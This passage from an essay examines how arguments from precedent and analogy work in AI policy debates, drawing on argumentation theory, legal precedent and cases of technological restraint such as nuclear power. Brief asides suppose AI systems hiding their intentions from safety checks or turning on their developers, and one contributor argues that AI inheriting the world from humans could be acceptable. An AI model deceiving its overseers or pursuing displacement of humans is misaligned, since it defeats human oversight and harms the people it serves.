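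The laser cut steel and an AI system writes text, but this difference is idle at every strength of the claim unless someone explains how it affects whether companies keep their promises. Suppose instead the critic discovers that none of the laser makers had a working product until the two years were over, while AI companies already have products to sell. This difference defeats even the claim about what is possible, because the laser makers had no product to hold back and so were never an example of companies doing that.

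### Retreating to a weaker claim

A speaker can answer almost any difference by claiming less. Someone who first said that agreements between rivals work may, after hearing about the small town, say they only meant that such agreements are possible. If pressed further, they can say that such agreements are possible in some industry under some conditions, a claim so weak that hardly any difference can defeat it.

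Writing down the strength of the claim before discussing differences makes this retreat visible but doesn't prevent it, and sometimes retreating is the honest thing to do. The weaker claim still has to support what the speaker recommends. If a minister has said that rival companies would never hold back a product, one case in which they did proves the minister wrong. That case may also be a good enough reason to invite AI companies to talks, which require little commitment. But it doesn't justify abandoning a planned law on the assumption that the companies will restrain themselves.

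In *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, Walton and Hyra (2018) distinguish between persuading someone of a view and deciding together what to do. They worry that a persuasive analogy may lead people to act for the wrong reasons. The example of the laser makers might persuade a sceptic that companies are capable of restraint, but a committee deciding whether to rely on that restraint needs to know how often it lasts.

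Critics can also cheat by attacking a stronger claim than the speaker made. Aristotle noticed this in the law courts, where an accuser would argue from what usually happens and the defendant would reply that it does not always happen. The judges would then wrongly conclude that the charge was improbable. Aristotle thought the defendant should have to show that the charge was unlikely, not just uncertain. Similarly, one broken agreement refutes someone who says companies always keep their agreements, but not someone who says they usually do.

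### A generalisation made to fit

A harder problem is that the speaker may have invented the general claim to fit a single case. The laser makers were rival companies, but they were also manufacturers and neighbours. Each description yields a different generalisation, and a speaker can choose whichever one covers AI. Aristotle gives a deliberately bad example of reasoning from a single instance: lovers are useful to their countries, because the love of Harmodius and Aristogeiton led to the downfall of the tyrant Hipparchus. Even if the story is true, it shows only that one pair of lovers was useful.

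Trudy Govier raises a similar worry about predictions from analogy. *Arguments by Analogy and What We Can Learn about Them from Aristotle* (2014) sets out Govier's analysis, in which these arguments have an unstated premise that most things with the shared features also have the predicted one. Govier calls this premise a hasty generalisation, typically from a single case. If Govier is right, the argument-from-example test may only make a bad argument explicit, though people could then at least challenge the premise.

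Govier has also argued, as Walton and Hyra report, that an analogy is unnecessary if the audience already accepts the principle behind it. This suggests a dilemma for arguments from example. People who already accept the general claim don't need the case, and one case should not convince people who don't. The dilemma doesn't apply to existence claims, since one case is enough to prove them. For stronger claims, a case can be useful as one piece of evidence among several.

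It's sensible to test the claim on cases other than those that suggested it, by asking whether other rival companies held back products and kept their word. The answer will depend on which cases people choose, which is itself a problem. It also helps to ask why each condition in the claim should matter. For example, being neighbours would help companies catch cheats, but it's harder to see why the colour of the laser beam would make a difference.

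The general claim may also change during the debate. A contributor to an online forum imagines someone who argues that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because both might do more harm than good. When an opponent objects that cigarettes are addictive, the speaker replies that addiction is just one kind of risk to which people cannot meaningfully consent, and that AI poses others. This new claim may well be better than the original, but the speaker formed it to get around an objection about cigarettes, so the cigarette example is a poor test of it.

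### Do Walton's questions lead to true conclusions?

Lumer objects to Walton's approach as a whole. In Lumer's view, the purpose of an argument is to give people justified beliefs, so a good argument should ensure that its conclusion is true, close to the truth or probably true. Most of Walton's schemes do not do this as they stand. Of the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the collection by Walton and colleagues, Lumer counts 28 as valid, including five that need an extra premise that is true by definition. In an earlier paper, *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer called many of the schemes fallacious by this standard.

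Many of the remaining 76 schemes would be much stronger with an added premise, such as that the pattern holds in the vast majority of cases. Walton and colleagues deliberately leave such premises out, partly because they think it risky to attribute to speakers claims they didn't make. Lumer finds only one critical question in the collection that asks for a missing premise, and almost half the schemes have no critical questions.

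Walton and colleagues rely on the opponent instead, saying that an argument may fail if someone asks an appropriate critical question and the speaker does not answer it. The result therefore depends on who is present. If nobody at a public hearing knows that the laser makers were neighbours, nobody will ask about it, and a weak argument will stand.

The philosopher J. Anthony Blair admired Walton's project, but in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) he asked how anyone can know which questions belong on a list and when the list is complete. He also asked what gives the schemes their force, since a way of arguing can be common without being good.

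Walton and colleagues treat such arguments as defeasible, so they do not promise certainty. They point out that logic textbooks long treated appeals to expert opinion as a fallacy, although courts needed them. Blair thinks this kind of reasoning can be stronger than Walton allows. For example, if a specialist who has examined someone's arthritic knee prescribes ibuprofen, and there is no reason to distrust the advice, the case for taking the drug is very strong.

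Lumer's criticism seems right about claims that something usually happens, but it does not affect claims that something has happened at least once. If the laser makers held back a profitable product and kept their agreement, then rival companies have done this at least once. For any stronger claim, the argument-from-example test requires the speaker to state the premise that Lumer finds missing, but the speaker still has to find evidence for it. An argument that passes has survived one named difference, and there may be others that nobody has mentioned.

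### Evidence or illustration

People also mention past cases just to make an idea vivid. When they do, they may not be making an argument that a difference between the cases could defeat. Walton and Hyra likewise distinguish arguments by analogy from statements that two things are similar.

In discussions of AI safety, it is often unclear which of these a speaker is doing. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accepts that analogies can help explain ideas, but complains that people consistently mistake them for arguments. Barnett thinks they often give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists. Some readers replied that nobody can think about a new subject without analogies. Another suggested using them to find ideas worth investigating, then checking by other means whether the ideas are true.

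The forum contributor who wrote about cigarettes has set up a public bank of analogies for AI safety, where people can submit comparisons and points for or against existing ones. Entries take the form "A is like B in that C", which includes the shared property but not how strong a conclusion the comparison should support.

One way to tell whether a case is evidence or illustration is to delete it and see whether the conclusion loses any support. The contributor admits that a simple comparison often adds little. Adding "like cigarettes" to the claim that AI might do more harm than good gives hardly any more reason to believe it, and may start an argument about smoking. The comparison is more useful against someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good, because cigarettes are evidence that some technology can.

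The same confusion can affect lists of differences. David Manheim's post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* lists several ways AI differs from dangerous pathogens. For instance, pathogens attack human bodies, whereas AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure and the economy. A reader called Steve objected that a difference cannot be compelling in itself and can only invalidate, or fail to invalidate, a particular point. Steve and Manheim, for example, have very similar anatomy but probably quite different tastes in films.

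Steve imagined two conversations in which someone misuses Manheim's post. In one, a speaker says the world might fail to prepare for AI disasters even after a serious warning, and points to how little it has done about pandemics since COVID. The speaker claims only that such neglect is conceivable, so it doesn't matter that AI can do harm in more ways than a virus can.

In the other conversation, someone says that spreading knowledge is always good, so developers should publish even the most powerful AI systems. The speaker replies by asking whether it would be good to publish a recipe for a new pandemic. If it would not, then spreading knowledge is not always good, no matter how little AI resembles a virus. The speaker has refuted the general claim but has not yet shown that publishing powerful AI would be bad.

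Manheim replied that the post had presented the differences as a caution and had said they were not enough on their own to reject similar approaches. Manheim had also seen people make careless comparisons between the two fields. Steve seems to be right about the logic, but Manheim's list is still useful to someone who has not yet decided what to claim, because it shows where a claim such as "what works against pathogens usually works against other dangerous technologies" is likely to fail.

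## How do courts decide that an earlier case does not apply?

In the 1932 case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but Britain's highest court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her. If a faulty hairdryer later burns someone, a court must decide whether the ginger beer case applies only to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure people if its maker is careless.

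One case fits many generalisations, a problem the laser makers also raised, but courts have had much more practice at dealing with it. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts have to follow certain earlier decisions even if they disagree with them. The binding part is the ratio, the earlier court's ruling on the disputed point of law. Other remarks in the judgment, called obiter dicta, are not binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, judges very rarely spell out the ratio, so later courts have to work it out from the judgment as a whole. The reasoning in the judgment usually shows how general the ruling is.

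Even when a new case falls within the ratio of an earlier one, a court can distinguish the earlier case if it finds a difference that matters. This means the court declines to follow the ruling without calling it wrong. A lower court can distinguish a higher court's decision, although it cannot overrule it.

### What a court may add to an old rule

A trustee looks after property for someone else. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives a painting to someone who doesn't know the gift is wrongful. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in this way must return it. In a later case, the recipient of a similar gift has since used it as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it, on the ground that people must return such gifts unless they have relied on them to their own disadvantage.

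The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a rule still binds later courts that rewrite it in this way, because they can only narrow it. They must keep every condition in the old rule, though they may add another, and the narrowed rule must still justify the result in the earlier case. The exception for people who relied on the gift is allowed because the first recipient had not relied on it. An exception for people who acted in good faith would not be, because the first recipient acted in good faith and still had to return the painting.

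A court cannot distinguish an earlier case by pointing to a fact that was present in it. The earlier court reached its decision despite that fact, and treating it as decisive now would imply that the decision was wrong.

Raz's condition allows silly exceptions. A judge who disliked the ruling could say that it covers paintings but not houses, which would be consistent with the first result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests also requiring the new fact to give a better reason against the earlier result than the old facts did on their own. A house would then have to raise a concern that a painting does not. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

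### Cases as lists of factors

Researchers have tried to make the comparison precise enough for a computer. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley, working with Edwina Rissland, developed HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade-secret cases. This approach represents a case as a list of factors, which are typical patterns of facts that each favour one side. HYPO could also record the degree of a factor, such as how many outsiders the owner had told the secret.

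Here is an invented example. A company has a secret formula for glue. A rival poses as a customer and tricks the company into revealing it. The company sues and wins. The case has three factors:

- **Deceived:** the rival got the formula by a trick, which favours the company.
- **Secured:** the company kept the formula in a safe, which also favours the company.
- **Disclosed:** the company had told several outsiders the formula, which favours the rival.

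If another company cites this case, its opponent can use only two kinds of difference. The new case may lack a factor that helped the earlier winner, or it may have an extra factor that helps the side that lost. Any other difference is neutral or strengthens the company's position.

In the 1990s Vincent Aleven developed CATO, a program for teaching law students that also included the reasons each factor matters. Suppose the company in the new case had no safe. Its lawyer can downplay this difference by pointing out that the staff signed confidentiality agreements, because a safe and an agreement both show that a company tried to keep its secret. If nothing else shows such an effort, the opposing lawyer can emphasise the missing safe. Downplaying is the legal version of replying that something else in the target case serves the same function.

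In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. They tested language models from 2025, including GPT-5, on artificial pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors each. Every model listed the distinctions perfectly. But when asked for all the significant ones, the five models designed to reason step by step gave the correct set in only 11 to 34 per cent of cases. A single mistake made the whole answer count as wrong, and newer models may well do much better. Still, the gap suggests that judging differences is much harder than listing them, even when someone has already written down the factors and the reasons behind them.

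### How a decision ranks reasons

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides. The philosopher John Horty, building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, wanted to know which decisions a precedent leaves open. In Horty's reason model, a court ranks the reason it relied on above all the factors on the losing side, and later courts must decide consistently with this ranking.

Suppose the court in the glue case said that the company won because of the deception, and so ranked deception above disclosure. A later court must also find for the company if there was deception and the rival has no factor in its favour that the first case lacked. Each row of the table changes only one thing about the first case.

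| Change in the new case | Is the later court free to find for the rival? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can work out the formula by analysing the glue | Yes. This is a new factor for the rival, and the first court never weighed it |
| The company told no outsiders | No. The company's position is even stronger than before |
| The company had no safe | No. The first court did not rely on the safe |
| The product is paint | No. This favours neither side |

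The precedent applies even more strongly when the company told no outsiders, because deception that was enough to win the earlier case despite disclosure must also be enough without disclosure.

In the first row, the court may find for the rival but does not have to. If it does, it cannot give the disclosure as its only reason, because the first court ranked deception above disclosure. It can say that a formula anyone could work out deserves less protection. Raz's condition gives the same answer, since an exception for such formulas would not change the result of the first case. Horty has proved that the two approaches are equivalent in general.

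The missing safe shows why the court's stated reason matters. CATO would count the lack of a safe as a distinction that the rival's lawyer can raise. In Horty's model it makes no difference, but only because the first court relied on deception alone. If that court had relied on both the deception and the safe, a later court would be free to decide a case without a safe differently.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Precedential Constraint* that these models should treat each issue in a case separately. Whether the formula was still a secret, for example, is a different issue from whether the rival obtained it improperly. A new fact about the trick may therefore not affect the earlier ruling on secrecy. Treating issues separately seems right for historical precedents too, as with the separate functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

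### Autonomous weapons

When a new technology appears, lawyers often ask which older thing it resembles. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, considers machines that can select and attack targets on their own. One could compare them to weapons, whose design the law regulates, or to soldiers, whose behaviour it regulates.

For example, the choice of analogy decides in advance whether an autonomous weapon is lawful under the rule that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. If the machine counts as a weapon, it is lawful, because a commander can use it in a way that respects the rule. But soldiers must be able to tell soldiers from civilians themselves, which the machines of 2018 could not do, so using the machine is unlawful if it counts as a soldier.

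Crootof found that both sides in the debate over banning autonomous weapons switch between comparing them to soldiers and comparing them to other weapons. Supporters of a ban say that robots, unlike human soldiers, cannot show mercy, but they also say that states have banned weapons before. Opponents say that commanders can use the machines lawfully, as they can other weapons, but also that robots, unlike soldiers, don't get tired or take revenge.

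Switching analogies can be legitimate. A driverless truck might count as a vehicle under speed limits, but as a driver when a court decides who is liable for a crash. Each side should explain to its opponents why the analogy suits the particular question.

Crootof also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who may act unpredictably and whom international courts cannot convict of war crimes. The law forbids armies to use child soldiers mainly to protect children from the horrors of war. Machines do not need that protection, so the ban on child soldiers does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, even if the two are alike in other ways.

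Animals are a closer match. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. It trained them with its own tanks, so on the battlefield the dogs sought out the familiar smell of Soviet ones. But there is almost no international law about animals in combat, so even a close analogy gives lawyers no rule to borrow.

Crootof concludes that all four analogies misrepresent legally relevant traits, and that states need new law for the questions that analogies cannot resolve. Charles Dunlap, by contrast, argues that states should insist on strict adherence to the existing law of war instead of creating special rules for every new weapon. An analogy that misrepresents a trait can still be used for questions where that trait doesn't matter, and Crootof accepts that existing law can often stretch to cover new machines. The case for new law is more convincing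 for weapons that keep learning in the field, because reviewing their design before use may not reveal how they will behave.

She also objects that analogies limit the imagination. A weapon, a soldier, a child and a dog each have a single body, but an autonomous weapon could be a network of sensors and drones, or a piece of malicious software. Comparing factors would not reveal this problem if nobody had thought of such weapons when drawing up the list of factors.

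### What carries over to policy debate

The rule against distinguishing an earlier case by a fact that was also present in it is just as useful outside the courts. Los Alamos guarded its secrets, and Soviet spies still obtained them. A critic of Toby Ord's forecast that key ideas will leak from AI companies therefore has to show more than that the companies guard them. The critic has to show that they guard their secrets better than Los Alamos did, or in some way that would have stopped the spies.

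We can also use Raz's condition to test a critic's version of the lesson. The claim that secrets leak from large projects only when hackers can reach them fails, because spies got secrets out of Los Alamos without hacking. The claim that secrets leak only when some of the staff sympathise with a rival fits the case. But the critic still needs evidence from other projects that this narrower lesson is true, whereas a court can make a narrower rule binding by adopting it.

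Historical precedents also don't bind anyone. Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, compares learning from the past to boiling an egg. Someone who boils an egg for six minutes and likes the result will do the same next time because six minutes is the right time, not because their earlier decision binds them. Judges, however, sometimes have to follow an earlier decision even if they disagree with it. Justice Byron White dissented in *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 US Supreme Court decision that requires police to tell suspects their rights before questioning them in custody. He still felt obliged to follow it in a 1981 case.

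A judge usually cannot swap an unwelcome precedent for another, but people in a policy debate can choose their precedents. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. As Schauer points out, a comparison with Idi Amin might have been about as plausible, and the United States never went to war with Amin's Uganda. A critic who finds no relevant difference between Saddam and Hitler can still ask why the president did not mention Amin.

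A critic can also argue that the earlier decision was a mistake, although a lower court cannot avoid a binding precedent that way. This is a good reply even to an argument about fairness. If a government was wrong to make chemical companies report accidents, it should change that rule instead of extending it to AI companies.

Historical cases have no agreed ratio either. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why the Soviet spies succeeded, so there is no official answer to whether the staff's sympathies were essential or incidental. Historical cases also lack an accepted list of factors. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* argues that the similarities people see between cases depend on their knowledge and training. Trade-secret lawyers share much of their knowledge and training, and CATO could work with a list of 26 factors. But people who debate AI policy come from many fields, and a physicist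 and a diplomat may notice different things about the same treaty.

Finally, courts use precedents largely to treat like cases alike, which is closer to Govier's a priori analogies than to prediction, while people in policy debates often want a forecast. A five-to-four Supreme Court decision binds lower courts as firmly as a unanimous one, but if the Soviet spies succeeded only through luck, their success is much weaker evidence that the next spies will succeed.

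## How much can a few past technologies prove?

A precedent can be weak evidence even if none of the differences a critic names undermines it, because it is only one case and the speaker chose it. President Bush could have mentioned Idi Amin instead of Hitler. Similarly, someone who thinks governments can hold back AI may point to human cloning, and an opponent may point to electricity. Each comparison may be fair, but neither shows what usually happens.

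### Two classes, two answers

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers. But every driver belongs to many classes. A 19-year-old with an old Volvo is both a teenager and a Volvo owner, and the two groups may have very different accident rates. The insurer can look up 19-year-olds with old Volvos because there are plenty of them, but narrowing a class of technologies in the same way soon leaves one case or none.

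Suppose the question is whether governments could hold back advanced AI for several decades. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, compares AI with other technologies that sound scary, such as weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of medical research. Governments often restrict these, sometimes successfully. For example, only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that pausing AI would be more like pausing electricity in 1880, because most other progress will come to depend on AI. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine and the computer, and it is hard to think of a country that held one of these back for long once it could afford it. Restraint seems quite possible if AI is compared with the scary technologies, but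 nearly hopeless if it is compared with the general-purpose ones.

Both classes are defensible, because AI is frightening and also useful across the economy. Choosing between them requires a view about why restrictions succeed or fail. Heninger's class is the better guide if restrictions succeed when the public is afraid, but electricity is a better guide if they fail when too many businesses would lose money.

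Whether an example is typical also depends on the class it is used to represent. Human cloning is fairly typical of biomedical techniques that alarm people, but very untypical of new technologies, because governments leave most of those alone.

The ideal class would contain technologies that were both frightening and expected to transform the economy. Nuclear power may be the closest match. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. This helps explain why nuclear power comes up so often in these debates, but it is only one technology.

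### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Matthew Barnett mainly objects that people choose AI risk analogies for the picture they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on the people who raised it, but it is no better evidence than the dog that AI is likely to do so.

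Barnett makes the same objection to a comparison with evolution. According to this comparison, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people do not make that their aim, so AI systems might likewise end up with aims that their developers did not intend. Barnett asks why people don't instead compare training an AI with how a person learns during a lifetime. Barnett also thinks that people who worry about AI apply a double standard, because they readily find flaws in reassuring analogies, such as the claim that AI is just a tool like Google Maps.

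Barnett accepts past cases as members of a reference class, but only if the person citing them has deliberately searched for all the relevant examples, including unwelcome ones. Otherwise, Barnett prefers detailed arguments about AI itself. One reader replied that nobody has a detailed theory of AI systems that don't exist yet. Barnett expects AI to fit into society fairly smoothly, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader objected that this expectation is an intuition with no stated reasoning, whereas an analogy at least makes clear what the argument is.

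The reader also pointed out that people can always dispute a reference class, which is a problem for Barnett's demand because nobody can search for all the relevant examples without first deciding what is relevant. The demand is still somewhat useful if people name the class before they look at the outcomes. For example, someone who chooses "animals that people raise from birth" then has to include dogs.

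### Two collections of restrained technologies

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, has surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though the technologies seemed strategically promising, and often inevitable, at the time. His short published survey has 17 entries, some of which cover several projects. For centuries, investors in England didn't build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. States pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

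The reasons for past restraint range from treaties and public pressure to cost and bureaucratic infighting. Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint, but does not conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise. Several conditions that helped in the past seem weak or absent in AI, such as a single institution in charge or a long development period with no profitable products along the way.

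Heninger's collection, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, has a narrower criterion. It covers cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product for fear of bankruptcy does not count. Heninger has investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises roughly as follows.

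| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Restraint dates from | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
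| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

Heninger concludes from the nuclear case that technological development is not inevitable, and that small groups can block single projects and then build a national movement on that success. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of all three cases, attributes the outcomes mostly to social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on. They treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

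These collections can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts lists another 11 plausible cases that it has not investigated, from airships to fracking, bringing the total to 14. People would have resisted 70 per cent of such temptations if there had been 20 in history, but only 1 per cent if there had been 1,400. The list would look the same in both cases, because AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and kept only those in which someone resisted.

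Even a random sample of three technologies would be weak evidence. Suppose three tempting technologies were drawn at random and people had resisted all of them. If the true rate of resistance were only 37 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Any rate from 37 to 100 per cent would remain fairly plausible.

AI Impacts' stated aim is to find out when restraint works, not how often, but this also requires cases in which restraint failed. Heninger's study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), includes one. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government adopted a huge nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate. The programme faced significant protests, but they achieved much less than protests elsewhere, and nuclear power came to supply about 70 per cent of France's electricity. Italy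 held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987 and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. The technology was much the same in both countries, so its features alone can't explain the different outcomes. Perhaps it mattered that Italians got to vote, although the two countries differed in other ways too.

### Missing cases and false ones

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Maas thinks it makes restraint look rarer than it is. The weapons that states built are better known than the ones they decided against. When a state drops a project because of its risks, people may also later assume that it would never have worked.

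The opposite mistake is to count a technology as restrained when it wasn't good enough. Maas's survey says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine. One reader found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries. Lithium-ion batteries now store roughly four times as much energy per kilogram as they did in the early 1990s, and the batteries of 1900 were far worse. Another reader replied that the causes were linked, since people saw electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need hand-cranking. If the first reader is right, the electric car is not an example of restraint, and it fails the third step of the argument-from-example test.

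It is similarly unclear whether anyone in Heninger's cases was really tempted, which AI Impacts calls the biggest reason to question the cases. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. Geoengineering would benefit the whole world, so no single company could charge for most of the value.

Heninger directly estimates how strong the temptation to build nuclear power was in the United States. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, largely because safety rules became stricter and kept changing. Heninger assumes that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save 0.2 × 4 billion × $20, or $16 billion a year. It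 would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But the direct saving compared with natural gas would be marginal, so a power company that could burn gas may have had little temptation to build nuclear plants.

Germany is a better example, because its reactors were already running and clearly worked. According to a study that Heninger cites, closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, in less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year. This supports the existence claim that a government can give up a working technology even when doing so leaves its citizens considerably worse off, and no difference between reactors and AI can weaken that claim.

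Whether restraint is feasible for AI is a harder question. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A reader of Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, so regulators will find it harder to win political support. These differences affect the incentive to develop a technology, so they count against any claim that restraint usually works when the stakes are high.

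Most of the cases also concern only one or two countries. A reader of Maas's survey pointed out that few people doubt a single country could slow its own AI industry, and that the question is whether this would slow AI worldwide. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* says that the United States could stop building data centres but could not stop China. Heninger replies that innovation in most industries happens in a few places and does not simply move abroad when regulators crush it. US rules seem to have held back reactor research everywhere, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. This is a good answer for an industry with one centre, but AI developers in China would probably continue even if American developers stopped.

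### Can a pause become permanent?

People on both sides of the AI debate cite nuclear power as a pause that never ended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Barnett thinks such a pause would probably do more harm than good, and describes three ways it could happen. Governments could ban the technology. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone builds anything, as happened with nuclear power in the United States.

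Barnett thinks a temporary AI pause would tend to continue by default. If companies had to prove their systems were safe before the pause could end, they might not manage it for decades, because a system could hide its intentions.

Since Barnett and Heninger wrote, several of the countries they relied on have begun to move back toward nuclear power. In September 2026, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The law came into force on 15 October (ADVANT Nctm, *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power*, 2026). In June, the Swiss parliament backed a proposal to allow new plants (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026). Taiwan shut down its last working plant in 2025, but in November 2026 its voters chose to scrap the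 policy behind the phase-out (Business Standard, *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use*, 2026). The US regulator issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

None of these decisions has produced electricity yet. The Italian law does not authorise any reactors, and the Taiwanese vote does not restart any. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US utility that received an earlier permit, has not announced when it will start building, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. So nuclear power is good evidence that a restriction with no end date can last for nearly four decades in a rich democracy, but it no longer supports the claim that such restrictions are permanent.

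The reasons for the reversals may matter more than their number. Italy's government cites climate targets, rising demand for electricity and insecure fuel supplies since Russia invaded Ukraine. Support for new plants is strongest among Italians too young to remember Chernobyl. A restriction can apparently weaken as its drawbacks grow and fewer people remember the accident that prompted it. If the benefits of AI keep growing, a long pause would come under the same pressure, perhaps sooner.

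Pauses on other technologies have ended in different ways. Barnett notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty five years later. But these two kinds of pause are defined by how they ended, so the distinction can't be used to predict how an AI pause would end. A prediction would need a feature that was visible at the start, such as whether the people who imposed the pause wanted to resume the work.

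Heninger and Barnett also disagree about how long a pause could last. Heninger says most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that this evidence is useful for thinking about a century but not a thousand years. Barnett argues that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a world government, because any country that broke it could become extremely rich. Barnett's own precedent is tax havens, which governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate because individual countries profit from being havens.

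Barnett also notes that the cost of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its original level after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Reactors had no such trend to offset the restrictions. Fewer orders gave builders less practice, which kept costs high and reduced orders further. Heninger expects something similar in AI, with progress in algorithms slowing sharply as money and talent move to other industries. The dispute depends on whether a ban would stop the price from falling or only raise it once, which can't be determined from past bans on nuclear power.

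### Is AI unlike everything before it?

In *This time is always different* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI has a reference class even if it is unprecedented, because most of the big changes of the last few centuries were also unprecedented in some respect. Hanson rejects some of the alleged differences, such as the idea that AI systems will merge into a single agent. Hanson thinks others, such as the speed of the change or the possibility that AI systems will lie, do not take AI out of the class of big changes. Regions that blocked such changes have on average fared badly, so Hanson wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the rest.

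Hanson is right that novelty alone proves little, since electricity was new too. But Hanson's class of past changes has problems. One reader pointed out that when opponents of a change are right, they usually win and the change never happens, so the changes that did happen may have a better record than the ones people stopped would have had. Another noted that the evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, which may be a poor guide to a worldwide pause. The class also could never include a change that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to record it.

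Hanson also says that people have typically blocked changes indefinitely, and that no committee has ever had the power to delay a change until it seemed good and then allow it. The genetic engineering moratorium looks like a partial counterexample, although the scientists involved imposed it on themselves. When a reader asked for examples of indefinite blocking, Hanson named nuclear energy. The reader answered that the United States, China and France each have more than 50 working reactors, and Hanson replied that the potential was vastly larger.

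The forum contributor who compared AI with electricity also argues that even the risk of extinction is not really new. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, the arrival of farming could mean the end of their culture, and so of everything that mattered to them. Many such cultures did disappear, but humanity continued. The contributor argues that the world could likewise continue after humans if AI systems inherited it.

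This is mostly an argument about what people should value, which the example can't settle. It shows that people have lost their whole world before, but not that they should have accepted the loss or that people today should. Other humans also survived after the hunter-gatherers were gone, which is a highly relevant difference for anyone who cares about human survival.

Another contributor objects that people can use "AI is different" to dismiss any precedent, because the AI they mean does not exist yet and they can imagine it differing in whatever way their argument needs. The objection is fair when the speaker names no specific difference, but a reader gave an example that does name one. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but it would be foolish to infer that AI won't, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it.

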